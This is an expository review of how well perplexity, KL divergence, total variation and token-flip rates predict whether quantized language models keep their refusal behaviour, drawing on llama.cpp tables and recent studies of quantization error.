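# Perplexity and KL divergence as predictors of safety retention in quantized language models

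## What do perplexity, KL divergence and flip rates measure?

Quantization shrinks a language model by storing its weights, the numbers learned in training, in fewer bits each. A model that needs a large graphics card at 16 bits per weight may fit on a laptop at four or five. Rounding the weights also changes the model's behaviour a little. To estimate quickly how much, most people who quantize models use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a fixed text, or Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the quantized model's predictions differ from the original's. Some also count how often the most probable next token changes.

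Perplexity, KL divergence and flip rates take little compute to measure, and none of them requires sending the model a harmful request. Many models are trained to refuse such requests, but quantization may weaken that training, and anyone who downloads a quantized copy gets what remains. Whether these metrics can predict how much remains depends first on what they measure.

### What rounding does to a model

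A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and the software uses these probabilities to pick one. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, so rounding the weights changes the probabilities.

Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, sets out the usual rounding rule. The software divides a weight w by a scale s, rounds to the nearest integer, adds an offset z and clips the result to the range that the available bits can hold. At run time it reverses the steps and computes with an approximate weight ŵ:

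q = clip(round(w / s) + z)

ŵ = s (q − z)

Four bits allow 16 different integers. Kurt treats the rounding error as noise spread evenly over one step of this grid. Under that approximation, each bit removed multiplies the variance of the error by about four. Formats limit the error by giving each small block of weights its own scale, so an unusually large weight coarsens the grid only for its own block.

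Quantization can make a model much smaller and faster. The documentation for the *quantize* tool in llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running models on one's own hardware, lists Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 14.96 GiB in 16-bit form and 4.58 GiB in the popular Q4_K_M format. On the same machine, the smaller version generates about 72 tokens a second instead of 29. Q4_K_M averages 4.89 bits per weight, rather than 4, because it also stores scales and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

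Four families of formats and methods come up again and again:

- GGUF is llama.cpp's file format, and its k-quants (Q4_K_M, Q2_K and so on) arrange the weights in super-blocks of 256, split into smaller groups that each have their own scale.
- GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, introduced, rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the ones still waiting so that they offset the error already made.
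- AWQ, the method of Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, runs sample text through the model to find the roughly 1% of weight channels that handle the largest internal signals, and scales those channels up before rounding so that they lose less.
- NF4, which comes from *QLoRA* (2023), places its 16 levels at quantiles of a normal distribution, so that they lie closest together near zero, where most weights are.

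Quantized copies of a model can differ even when they share a format. Someone making a Q2_K file can supply an importance matrix, a set of statistics from sample text that marks which weights matter most, or can choose a different precision for particular parts of the network. In the tables of llama.cpp's *Perplexity* documentation, Llama 3 8B in Q2_K takes up 2.96 GiB with or without an importance matrix, but its perplexity on the same text is about 8.65 with one and 9.75 without. Here, a "build" is one quantized copy of a model, made with one method, format and set of options, and the "original" is the same model at 16-bit precision.

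### Definitions

Take a fixed text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N. At position t, let pₜ(v) be the probability that the original gives to token v, and qₜ(v) the probability that the build gives to it. Perplexity involves one model at a time:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σₜ log pₜ(xₜ) ), with q in place of p for the build

A model that gave every token of the text a probability of one sixth would have a perplexity of 6. Lower is better. Perplexity depends only on the probability the model gives to each token that comes next in the text, not on how it spreads the remaining probability over the rest of the vocabulary.

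The other measures compare the two models:

KL divergence = (1/N) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log( pₜ(v) / qₜ(v) )

total variation = (1/N) Σₜ ½ Σᵥ |pₜ(v) − qₜ(v)|

token flip rate = the share of positions at which the most probable token under pₜ differs from the most probable token under qₜ

KL is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. At any position, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It weights each token by the original model's probability, so it rises most when the quantized build lowers the probability of tokens the original favoured. Swapping the two models gives a different value. Total variation at a single position is the largest change in the combined probability of any group of tokens.

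In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call perplexity and benchmark accuracy "capability" metrics, and KL and flips "distance" metrics. They argue that distance is the better thing to measure because a quantized model is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for the original. Perplexity is a poor measure of distance because gains and losses cancel. When they plotted the change in log-probability for each token of a Wikipedia text, the quantized model's values looked like the original's with symmetric noise added. Symmetric noise of any size does not change the average log-probability, so it does not change perplexity either. They call this an analogy, since real rounding error need not behave like added noise.

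If the text was sampled from the original model, the expected rise in log-perplexity from the original to the quantized model equals the KL divergence. On text written by people, the two values can differ.

### A worked example

Suppose a vocabulary of three tokens, and compare two positions.

| | Original | Build | KL (nats) | Total variation | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.10 | changes |
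| Case B | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.037 | 0.10 | stays the same |

The KL sum for case A is 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.40) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.50). The third token adds nothing because its probability is unchanged. The sum for case B is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.80) plus two terms of 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10).

Suppose case A is the first position of a reply to a harmful request, where the first token opens a refusal ("I", as in "I can't help with that") and the second opens a compliant reply ("Sure"). If the software always takes the most probable token, the original starts to refuse and the build starts to comply. If it samples instead, the chance of a compliant opening rises from 40% to 50%. In case B, taking the most probable token gives the same result for the original and the build, although the KL is two thirds larger than in case A. Total variation is the same in both cases. They differ in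 the margin between the first and second choice, which is 0.10 in case A and 0.85 in case B. The next section discusses margins.

Perplexity is worse at detecting the change in case A, because it can stay the same. For example, a text might have two such positions, with the first token coming next at one and the second token at the other. The original gives the actual tokens probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40, and the build gives them 0.40 and 0.50. Both models have a perplexity of 2.24, even though the most probable token has changed at both positions.

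### Three things called a flip

"Flip" often means different things in different papers, which makes their results hard to compare. A token flip is a change in the most probable next token at one position. An answer flip is a benchmark answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Dutta and colleagues use this definition, which excludes changes from one wrong option to another. They note that including those would raise their counts on multiple-choice tests by another 20 to 40%. A refusal flip is a harmful request that the original model refuses but the quantized model fulfils.

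None of these implies another. A quantized model may open its reply with "Sure" and then decline, or open with an apology and then supply the instructions. A text can also contain thousands of token flips between near-synonyms without any change in the model's decisions.

Counting changed labels can also give a different result from comparing refusal rates. Suppose the original model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. The quantized build also refuses 90, but it answers five that the original refused and refuses five that the original answered. The refusal rate is unchanged, but the churn, the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction, is 10%. The five requests that only the build answers are refusal flips.

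### How people choose a build

llama.cpp's toolkit computes these metrics in two passes over a text. Contributors conventionally use the test portion of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. On the first pass, the tool runs the original model and saves its logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, for every position. The file is 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3. On the second pass, the tool runs the quantized model on the same text, compares its logits with the saved ones, and prints perplexity, mean KL and "Same top p", the percentage of positions at which both models have the same most probable token. The token flip rate is 100 minus that percentage.

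The published tables for Llama 3 8B date from 2024 and still serve as a reference. These are the builds made without an importance matrix:

| Build | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | Ratio to original | KL (nats) | Token flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 7.96 | 6.234 | 1.0004 | 0.0014 | 2.3% |
| Q6_K | 6.14 | 6.253 | 1.0035 | 0.0055 | 4.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 4.58 | 6.407 | 1.028 | 0.031 | 8.1% |
| Q2_K | 2.96 | 9.752 | 1.565 | 0.445 | 28.9% |

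The measures rank the quantized models in the same order but differ on the size of the change. With Q4_K_M, perplexity rises by less than 3%, while one token in twelve flips. With Q8_0, perplexity barely changes, yet more than one token in fifty flips. The original and quantized models get the same preceding text at every position, so the flip rate excludes the effect that a changed token would have on everything after it in a real conversation.

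Averages also hide a long tail of large changes. For the Q4_K_M build, the median change in the probability of the correct token is −0.02 percentage points, but at the worst one in a thousand positions the probability drops by 56 points or more. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a 3-bit AWQ build with its original token by token and found the highest average KL at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where a chain of reasoning can change course.

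Rounding error can distort very small KL values. To save space, llama.cpp stores the original model's scores as 16-bit integers, so comparing the original with its own saved scores gives a KL of 0.00055 instead of zero. That is a sizeable part of the 0.0014 reported for Q8_0. A separate llama.cpp table, which compares two 16-bit versions of one model, contains slightly negative values at some positions, although KL cannot be negative. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, traced the same fault in PyTorch, the most common machine learning library. For simple families of distributions, they found that over 85% of results were off by at least 1% once the true KL fell to about 0.001 in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 0.0000001 in 32-bit. This matters little for a 4-bit build, which differs more from its original, but an 8-bit build's KL may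 be mostly rounding error if it was calculated in 16-bit arithmetic.

KL figures from different works are rarely comparable. Dutta and colleagues average over the tokens of benchmark answer options, not over running text. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses 512-token stretches of WikiText by default. According to llama.cpp's documentation, its values depend strongly on the implementation.

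Most users never run these measurements and read a format's label instead. The manual page for Debian's *llama-quantize* lists many of the formats by file size and perplexity penalty. Q4_K_M, for example, appears as "4.58G, +0.1754 ppl @ Llama-3-8B". Users see that Llama-3-8B figure whatever model they are about to quantize. Kurt describes the advice on choosing a GGUF format as mostly anecdote and perplexity measurements. Nikolić and colleagues count hundreds of community builds for a single recent model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and observe that people use KL and perplexity because running a full set of benchmarks on every candidate takes too many resources.

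Researchers who design quantization methods also rely on perplexity. Frantar and colleagues called it "a very stringent accuracy metric" when they presented GPTQ. Lin and colleagues supported AWQ largely with WikiText perplexity. For one 6.7-billion-parameter model at 3 bits, plain rounding raised it from 10.86 to 23.54, while AWQ raised it only to 11.39. These figures don't measure refusal. The llama.cpp convention is to judge quantization loss mainly on base models, which haven't had the training that teaches a chat model to refuse. One reason is that this training tends to raise perplexity even as people rate the replies more highly.

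### What it means for a build to stay safe

A quantized model has retained its safety if it still refuses the harmful requests that the original refused, produces no biased or harmful output that the original did not, and has not started refusing harmless requests (over-refusal). Without the last condition, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

The tests in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) are fairly typical. They include harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard list, as well as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal), questions that invite common misconceptions, and questions that test for social bias. The language model gemma3:12b acts as the judge and gives each reply one of two labels, such as refusal or compliance. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests whose replies are labeled refusals. An older method,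 which takes less compute, searches replies for stock phrases like "I cannot". Kadadekar ran both and flagged any build on which they differed by 20 percentage points or more, a sign of how far detectors can err. Researchers can check such a judge against human labels, as Kharinaev and colleagues did in an audit of 66 quantized variants described in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026).

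A combined safety score can mislead. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of safety training, not quantization, compared two versions of a small model. One had a harmfulness rate of 1.1% on a standard test and an over-refusal rate of 10.3%, while the other had rates of 2.8% and 8.5%. The first version scored narrowly better overall, but only because the formula weighted harmfulness at three fifths and over-refusal at two fifths. A metric could predict the combined score well and still predict harmfulness or over-refusal poorly.

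### Three jobs for a predictor

Asking whether perplexity or KL "predicts safety" runs together three different uses, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The easiest use of these metrics is to flag broken builds. A Q2_K file that has lost a third of its predictive quality probably has other problems. A rough threshold is enough for this if some false alarms are acceptable.

Ranking good builds is harder. For someone choosing among a dozen 4-bit and 5-bit files that all perform close to the original on benchmarks, KL is useful only if the file with the lower KL is safer more often than chance would predict. A strong correlation over the whole range from 8 bits down to 2 does not establish this, because the badly damaged builds at the low end may account for all of it.

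The most demanding use of these metrics is to certify that a safety test can be skipped. This requires a pass mark, which exists for ordinary capabilities. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that added increasing amounts of noise to the weights of six models. All six kept their baseline accuracy on tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval as long as KL stayed below 0.01. If that limit applied to llama.cpp's figures, Q6_K would pass and Q4_K_M would exceed it by a factor of three. That is a rough assumption, because KL depends heavily on the text used to measure it. The experiment did not test refusal, so the limit cannot serve as a pass mark for safety without further evidence.

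Kadadekar says a rule for waiving safety tests must hold across model families and quantization methods, and must not approve a build whose safety has deteriorated while its quality looks fine. Kadadekar calls a build a hidden danger when its quality score improves or stays within 2 percentage points of the original's while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. These quality scores compare replies for wording, meaning and coherence, but do not include perplexity or KL, so judging those two metrics requires experiments that measure them alongside refusal.

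## How does a small divergence become a changed answer?

Perplexity and KL are averages over a whole text, but whether a model refuses can depend on a few tokens in one reply. Relating the averages to refusals requires knowing how many token choices change when the average changes by a given amount. There is now a fairly good estimate of that number for KL. Perplexity is a worse guide because large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

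### Why perplexity can stay flat

Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B chat to show how completely gains and losses can cancel. At the highest noise level, KL divergence reached 5.67 nats and the share of Wikipedia tokens that matched the model's top prediction fell from 61.3% to 21.5%, but perplexity stayed at 5.70.

The illustration overstates the case. Adding noise to log-probabilities gives probabilities that no longer sum to one, but a real model always rescales its scores so that they do. After rescaling, noise unrelated to the text raises log-perplexity, on average, by the KL divergence, so a KL divergence of 5.67 would have multiplied perplexity by about 290. Perplexity could have stayed at 5.70 only if its calculation skipped the rescaling.

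The exact relation depends on who wrote the text. If the original model wrote it by sampling, token v comes next with probability p(v), and the expected rise in log-perplexity at that position is

Σᵥ p(v) [ log p(v) − log q(v) ] = KL(p, q)

KL cannot be negative, so on such text a build can beat the original only by luck. On text written by people, tokens follow some unknown distribution h. A model's expected log-perplexity is then the entropy of h, which is the unpredictability of the text itself, plus KL(h, model). The entropy is the same for both models and drops out of the difference:

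expected rise in log-perplexity = KL(h, q) − KL(h, p)

Perplexity on human text measures how closely each model matches the human writers. The quantized build may match them as well as the original does, or better.

Case A in the earlier worked example shows all three outcomes. In that case, the build swaps the original model's probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 for the first two tokens. If the original model generated the text, log-perplexity rises by the KL of 0.022. If people wrote the text and chose the two tokens equally often, log-perplexity does not change. If they chose the second token 60% of the time and the first 30%, log-perplexity falls by 0.067, and the build looks better than the original.

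Two unrelated models can have similar perplexities even when their predictions differ greatly. *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (2025) gives the example of Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained separately. Their perplexities on Wikipedia text are 5.68 and 5.47, a gap of 0.038 in log-perplexity, but the KL divergence between them is 0.197.

Quantized builds are a milder case. In llama.cpp's tables for Llama 3 8B, Q4_K_M raises log-perplexity by 0.028 and has a KL of 0.031, while Q2_K raises it by 0.448 and has a KL of 0.445. At these two levels of quantization, rounding acts much like noise unrelated to the text, and the rise in log-perplexity reflects nearly all of the divergence. At higher precision, the two numbers differ by a larger proportion. For Q6_K, log-perplexity rises by 0.0035 and KL is 0.0055.

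A 3% rise in perplexity can accompany a change in one token choice out of twelve because perplexity reflects the average change in log-probability, while token choices depend on the individual changes, which are much larger. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses the approximation that, for two similar models, the variance of the differences in log-probability is about twice the KL. A KL of 0.031 therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.25, enough to raise or lower a token's probability by roughly a quarter. Most of these changes cancel, so the average log-probability falls by only 0.028.

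Rounding error also has a pattern. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that 8-bit quantization shifted the log-likelihoods of a set of texts in almost the same direction for eight Llama 2-type models, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.98. For models picked at random from different families, it was 0.67. This pattern can matter more than the difference in perplexity indicates. In an experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compared real rounding error in the model's internal signals with random noise of the same total power. Perplexity differed by 0.1 between the two, but among the questions that the full-precision model could answer, the model with random noise failed more than twice as many as the model with rounding error.

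### How answers change while accuracy does not

Benchmark accuracy has the same weakness as perplexity. Dutta and colleagues applied six quantization schemes to Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and ran seven benchmarks. Accuracy mostly stayed within 2 percentage points of the original model's, while as many as 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. The model with the most flips also lost 2.4 points of accuracy, so Llama 2 7B chat in a 4-bit format is a clearer example. Its accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, did not change, yet 6.09% of its answers flipped. With 1,838 questions, that means 56 answers went from right to wrong and 56 from wrong to right.

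This balance is surprising at first, because a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and a wrong answer on a four-option question can become right only by changing to one of the three other options. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the margin, here the gap in probability between the two most probable options. Answers with a smaller margin are easier to change. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 2 70B chat had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Quantizing it to 4 bits changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. About half of the wrong answers that changed became right, compared with a third if they had split evenly among the other three options. Overall, 3.2% of questions went from right to wrong and 2.4% went from wrong to right.

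Refusal may lack that balance. A model that refuses 99 of 100 harmful requests has 99 refusals to lose and one to gain.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Illusion of Equivalency* how much two models with the same accuracy can differ in which questions they get right. If each model answers a share α of questions correctly, the share that both get right can range from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to α. At 60% accuracy, the range is 20% to 60%. The same arithmetic applies to refusal. In the earlier example, the original and the build each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests, so there could be as many as ten refusal flips instead of five.

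KL tracked these changes much better than accuracy did. Its rank correlation with answer flips on MMLU was 0.981 across the combinations of model and quantization scheme. Flip rates ranged from 0.3% for 8-bit builds to 13.6% for the worst combination, so the correlation mainly shows that KL separates light damage from heavy damage.

Large shifts in token probabilities can also leave most answers unchanged. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) compared the base model Teuken-7B with its Q4_0 build on PIQA. The total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions after the question was 0.56, so more than half of the probability had moved to different tokens. Accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%, and 4.84% of answers flipped. The benchmark scores the full text of each option, and much of the shift in probability did not change which option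 scored higher.

Qamar and colleagues also prove that grouping tokens together cannot increase total variation. The possible opening tokens of a reply fall into two groups, those that begin a refusal and those that do not, so the chance of a refusing opening cannot change by more than the total variation at that position. This limit depends on the value at the opening of the reply, so an average over Wikipedia text cannot replace it.

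### Why flips grow as the square root of KL

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured KL, total variation and token flips for 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Some copies had weights quantized by plain rounding, GPTQ or AWQ, and others had a quantized attention cache. The rest had weights set to zero by one of three pruning methods, whole layers removed, or random noise added to the weights. Most of the texts were replies that the original model generated to maths problems, exam questions or Wikipedia excerpts, always taking its most probable token. The original and the copy then each predicted every token of those replies from the same preceding text.

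Suppose a change to the model shifts its logits by a small amount, on the order of ε. The margin between the top two tokens then also shifts by about ε. The top token changes only if this shift favors the runner-up and exceeds the margin, so only positions with margins below about ε are at risk. If margins near zero are fairly evenly distributed, the number of these positions is proportional to ε.

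KL is zero when ε is zero and positive whichever way the logits move, so it has no term proportional to ε. For small shifts it grows as ε²:

KL ≈ ½ Var(Δz)

flip rate ≈ ½ ρ × average |Δg|

Here Δz is the shift in the logits, and the variance is weighted by the original model's probabilities. Δg is the shift in the gap between the top two log-probabilities, and ρ is the density of positions where that gap is close to zero. The second line includes the ½ because a shift is about as likely to widen a narrow gap as to close it. In Felicio's measurements, 50.4% of shifts at positions with a narrow gap went against the leading token.

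Flips (changed tokens) grow in proportion to ε, and KL grows in proportion to ε², so flips grow as the square root of KL. Halving the number of flips therefore requires cutting KL to a quarter. Google's Gemma 3 models include versions trained to withstand 4-bit rounding. The 4-bit builds of those versions had 29% to 57% of the KL of ordinary 4-bit builds, but 55% to 77% of the flips.

The measurements closely fit the predicted square-root relation between flips and KL. The average exponent ranged from 0.48 to 0.53 depending on the text, compared with the predicted 0.5. For any one model and text, all nine kinds of alteration stayed within 5.5% of a shared curve on average. The relation held from a KL of about 0.001 up to 0.25. Beyond that, flips grew faster than the square root of KL, and plain rounding to 2 bits changed at least 94% of tokens.

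In 16-bit arithmetic, the top two tokens had exactly equal scores at a median of 1.16% of positions, and even a tiny change in the scores can break a tie. Felicio found that ties account for most flips when the alteration is very small, so very small flip rates need careful interpretation. This could affect the figures for 8-bit builds.

### Why total variation comes close to counting flips

The flip rate roughly equals total variation, with no square root needed. Across the 802 copies, the flip rate divided by total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the values lay between 0.89 and 1.29. So at a total variation of 0.03, about 3% of tokens change.

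The reason is easiest to see when only two tokens compete. As the first token's lead in log-probability grows, its probability rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, while a graph of whether it wins is a step from 0 to 1. If quantization shifts the lead by some amount, both graphs slide sideways by that amount, and the area between the old and new positions is the same for both. That area represents total variation for the curve and flips for the step. If leads of every size were equally common, average total variation would equal the flip rate.

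Real text departs from this in two ways. Narrow margins are more common than wide ones, which raises the ratio above one. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers the ratio by adding total variation without changing the top token. These effects largely offset each other because both are stronger in text with many plausible next tokens. Felicio also predicted the ratio with an average error of about 4% by simulating random noise on the original models' distributions, without using any measured flips.

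Nothing guarantees a ratio near one. Felicio proves only that the top token cannot change unless total variation at that position is at least half the margin in probability. In case B of the earlier example, the margin was 0.85, so a flip needed a total variation of at least 0.425, but the actual value was 0.10. The rule held at all 2.76 million flipped positions that Felicio checked. It also allows far more flips than occurred, since the copies reached a median of only 16% of the ceiling it sets. Ordinary compression spreads its error about as evenly as random noise would, but an alteration aimed at narrow margins could change many more tokens with the same total variation.

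### What a KL of 0.01 means

Multiplying the square root of KL by a factor gives a flip rate. That factor ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across the 54 combinations of model and text that Felicio studied. Most of the spread arises because published KL figures are averaged over tokens before the square root is taken.

Two texts with the same average KL can have different numbers of flips, because flips scale with the average square root of the KL across positions. Suppose one text has a KL of 0.01 at every position, and another has a KL of 0.25 at one position in 25 and zero elsewhere. Both have an average KL of 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 for the first text and 0.02 for the second. The second text should therefore have about a fifth as many flips.

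Maths solutions resemble the second text because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. The average of the square roots of the per-token divergences was 0.38 times the square root of the average divergence for maths solutions, compared with 0.75 for Wikipedia text. Total variation avoids this problem because it is proportional to ε at each token before averaging.

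| Reported KL (nats) | Changed tokens at the lowest factor | Changed tokens at the highest factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.03 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

The middle row matches the limit below which *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* found no loss of benchmark accuracy. In a 200-token reply, a build at that limit would rank a different token first at between 3 and 11 positions. The llama.cpp figures fit the upper part of the range, as expected for Wikipedia text. The factor for Llama 3 8B in Q4_K_M is 0.46, the same as Felicio's median for such text.

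Felicio then compared every pair of builds whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the build with the lower divergence changed more tokens.

| Builds compared | Backwards by KL | Backwards by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL divergence reliably ranks builds of the same model by how many tokens they change, if all are measured on the same text. Comparing KL figures from different model pages is much less reliable.

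For two further tests, Felicio registered predictions before generating the data. The first test used Python programs written by eight of the 19 models. For all eight, the square-root exponent and the ratio of flips to total variation stayed within their predicted ranges, with the ratio between 0.98 and 1.05. The other three predictions concerned the conversion from KL, and each failed for at least half of the models. One of these, that every kind of alteration would stay within 5.5% of a shared KL curve, failed for all eight, with deviations of up to 43%. This criterion was stricter than the earlier finding, and only 38% of the original model and text combinations would have met it. But the typical deviation was also larger on code, at 7.5% compared with 2.4% before. When measured against total variation instead of KL, the typical deviation on code was 2.7%.

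The second test, on three new models, included builds that ran on real quantized software instead of in simulation. Total variation did well but missed some of its targets. The ratio stayed within its expected band for 37 of 38 such builds, but on code its median fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo. When Felicio used one text to predict a model's flips on another, the median error was 10% to 16% for total variation and 34% to 53% for KL. If both models are available, counting the flips on the text of interest takes no more work than measuring either divergence and avoids the conversion.

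### What a changed token costs

A flip rate counts a swapped synonym and a reversed decision equally, so models with the same rate can perform very differently. Felicio pruned Gemma 3 4B by two methods until both copies had a KL of 0.10 on maths problems and nearly the same flip rate. The first method removed the smallest weights, and that copy scored 33.3 points lower than the original on those problems. The second, Wanda, chose weights based on both their size and their inputs, and that copy scored 4.8 points higher than the original.

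Answer flips still have some value as a warning. Among the larger models that Dutta and colleagues tested, builds with more flips on MMLU tended to get lower marks from GPT-4 for open-ended conversation. The Gemma pair shows how far two individual builds can depart from this tendency.

Measurements on fixed text also miss the effect of a changed token on the text that follows. When Llama 2 70B chat wrote out solutions to maths problems, 4-bit quantization flipped 18.3% of its answers, compared with 5.65% on multiple-choice exam questions. Its accuracy on the maths problems rose slightly, from 43.3% to 44.2%. Some tokens redirect the rest of the response. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* reports that the ratio of high-KL hesitation words, such as "Wait", to low-KL mathematical tokens was 0.57 in the original model and 1.15 in its 3-bit version.

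The first words of a refusal may be tokens of this kind. Felicio tested the conversion from divergence to flips on maths, exam questions, encyclopedia articles and code, so it remains untested on replies to harmful requests.

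## Can KL divergence rank builds that are all close to the original?

Between two builds of one model, the one with the lower KL divergence on a given text nearly always changes fewer tokens in that text. Someone choosing among several good 4-bit and 5-bit files needs to know whether the build with the lower KL also behaves better. KL is at best a weak guide to benchmark scores among such files. For refusal, nobody appears to have published a direct comparison across builds with quantized weights, so the evidence is indirect.

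### A comparison of 69 public builds

Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 publicly available GGUF builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a model specialised for code. The builds ranged from about 2 to 10 bits per weight. The researchers measured each build's KL on WikiText with llama.cpp and averaged its scores on benchmarks of coding, instruction following, tool calling and mathematics. For Devstral, the average also includes MMLU.

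They then calculated the rank correlation between KL and average score. It would be −1 if the build with the lower KL always scored higher, and 0 if the two were unrelated.

| Builds compared | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| All builds | −0.72 (28 builds) | −0.86 (41 builds) |
| KL below a cutoff | 0.00 (17) | −0.24 (16) |
| KL above the cutoff | −0.80 (11) | −0.94 (25) |
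| At least 99% of the original's score | −0.07 (18) | −0.23 (22) |

Among builds close to the original, which people are more likely to be choosing between, KL divergence correlates weakly or not at all with the score. For instance, one Qwen build with a KL of 0.0083 scored 0.718 on average, while another with a KL of 0.0285 scored 0.725. The correlation is stronger across all the builds, mostly because badly damaged files at 2 or 3 bits have both a high KL and a low score.

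Other metrics did no better. Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 variants, including the median and extreme values of KL, perplexity, the share of positions with the same top token, and measurements on longer stretches of text. None had a correlation stronger than 0.25 among the near-baseline builds of either model. Three of the variants are the ratio, the difference and the log-ratio of the same two perplexities, which always rank builds identically, so the 14 are not independent checks. KL measured only on replies to instructions, which is closer to how people use a chat model, had a correlation of −0.03 for Qwen and −0.21 for Devstral.

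The researchers also measured KL on individual coding problems, in case averaging over many texts obscured a pattern. For five Qwen builds, KL was typically only 8% to 22% higher on the problems a build failed than on those it passed. They then compared one build with each of five others, using only the 163 to 190 problems that exactly one of the pair solved. The build with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. However, all five comparisons include the same build, whose KL on WikiText is at least twice that of each of the others. The other build therefore probably had the lower KL on most problems, so the five results largely repeat one finding, that the shared build did well on code despite its higher KL.

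### How firm is the result?

The cutoff makes the main comparison partly circular. Nikolić and colleagues set it at a KL below which the correlation was not statistically significant (0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral), so the builds below it could not have shown a significant one. Their second definition, builds that keep at least 99% of the original's score, avoids this circularity but has a milder problem, because the selected builds score so similarly that there is little difference for KL to predict. The correlation became significant for Devstral when they included builds that had lost up to 2% of the original's score, and for Qwen at 2.5%.

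The samples are also small. With 17 builds, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval runs from −0.53 to +0.54 for the near-baseline Qwen builds and from −0.63 to +0.33 for Devstral, so neither rules out a moderately useful relationship.

Benchmark scores are noisy too. Two publishers made Q6_K builds of Devstral with the same size and the same KL of 0.0027, but one scored 0.697 and the other 0.711. That gap is two thirds of the range of scores among the 16 near-baseline Devstral builds, so noise could easily hide a modest link between KL and quality.

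KL can also be inaccurate for builds very close to the original. Yang and colleagues found that PyTorch's standard function, run in 16-bit arithmetic, understated the average KL of two 8-bit builds of a small Qwen model by 19.0% and 4.4%. When they quantized one layer at a time and ranked the 28 layers by KL, the same function put 19 of 378 pairs in the wrong order. Nikolić and colleagues used llama.cpp, not PyTorch, and most of their builds have a large enough KL that such errors don't matter.

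All four researchers are affiliated with ByteShape, a company that publishes quantized models and made 18 of the 69 builds. ByteShape made the highest-scoring Qwen build, which has the second-highest KL (0.0504) of the 17 near-baseline Qwen builds, and also made the build with the highest KL. A finding that KL hardly matters among good builds is therefore convenient for the company. Without those two builds, the Qwen correlation calculated from the published scores is about −0.28 instead of zero, though a correlation of that size is far from significant with only 15 builds. ByteShape made none of the 16 near-baseline Devstral builds, so its products don't affect the −0.24 correlation for that model.

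The results for both models are therefore consistent with a correlation of around −0.25 when ByteShape's builds are excluded. If that were the true value, the build with the lower KL would score higher in roughly 58% of pairs, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough for choosing a build.

### Volume and direction

Nikolić and colleagues explain the weak correlation by separating how many answers change from whether the changes help. Suppose a benchmark has N questions. Compared with the original, a build gains G questions that the original got wrong and loses L that the original got right. Its score changes by

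(G − L) / N

Let V be the volume of changes, G + L, and let f be the share of them that are improvements, G / V. Then G = fV and L = (1 − f)V, and substituting these gives

score change = V × (2f − 1) / N

The net shift in score equals the churn, V / N, multiplied by 2f − 1, where f is the share of changes that are improvements. If half the changes are improvements, the score stays the same however large V is. If a quarter are, the score falls by half the churn. The formula is exact when each question is marked right or wrong and the score is the share that are right.

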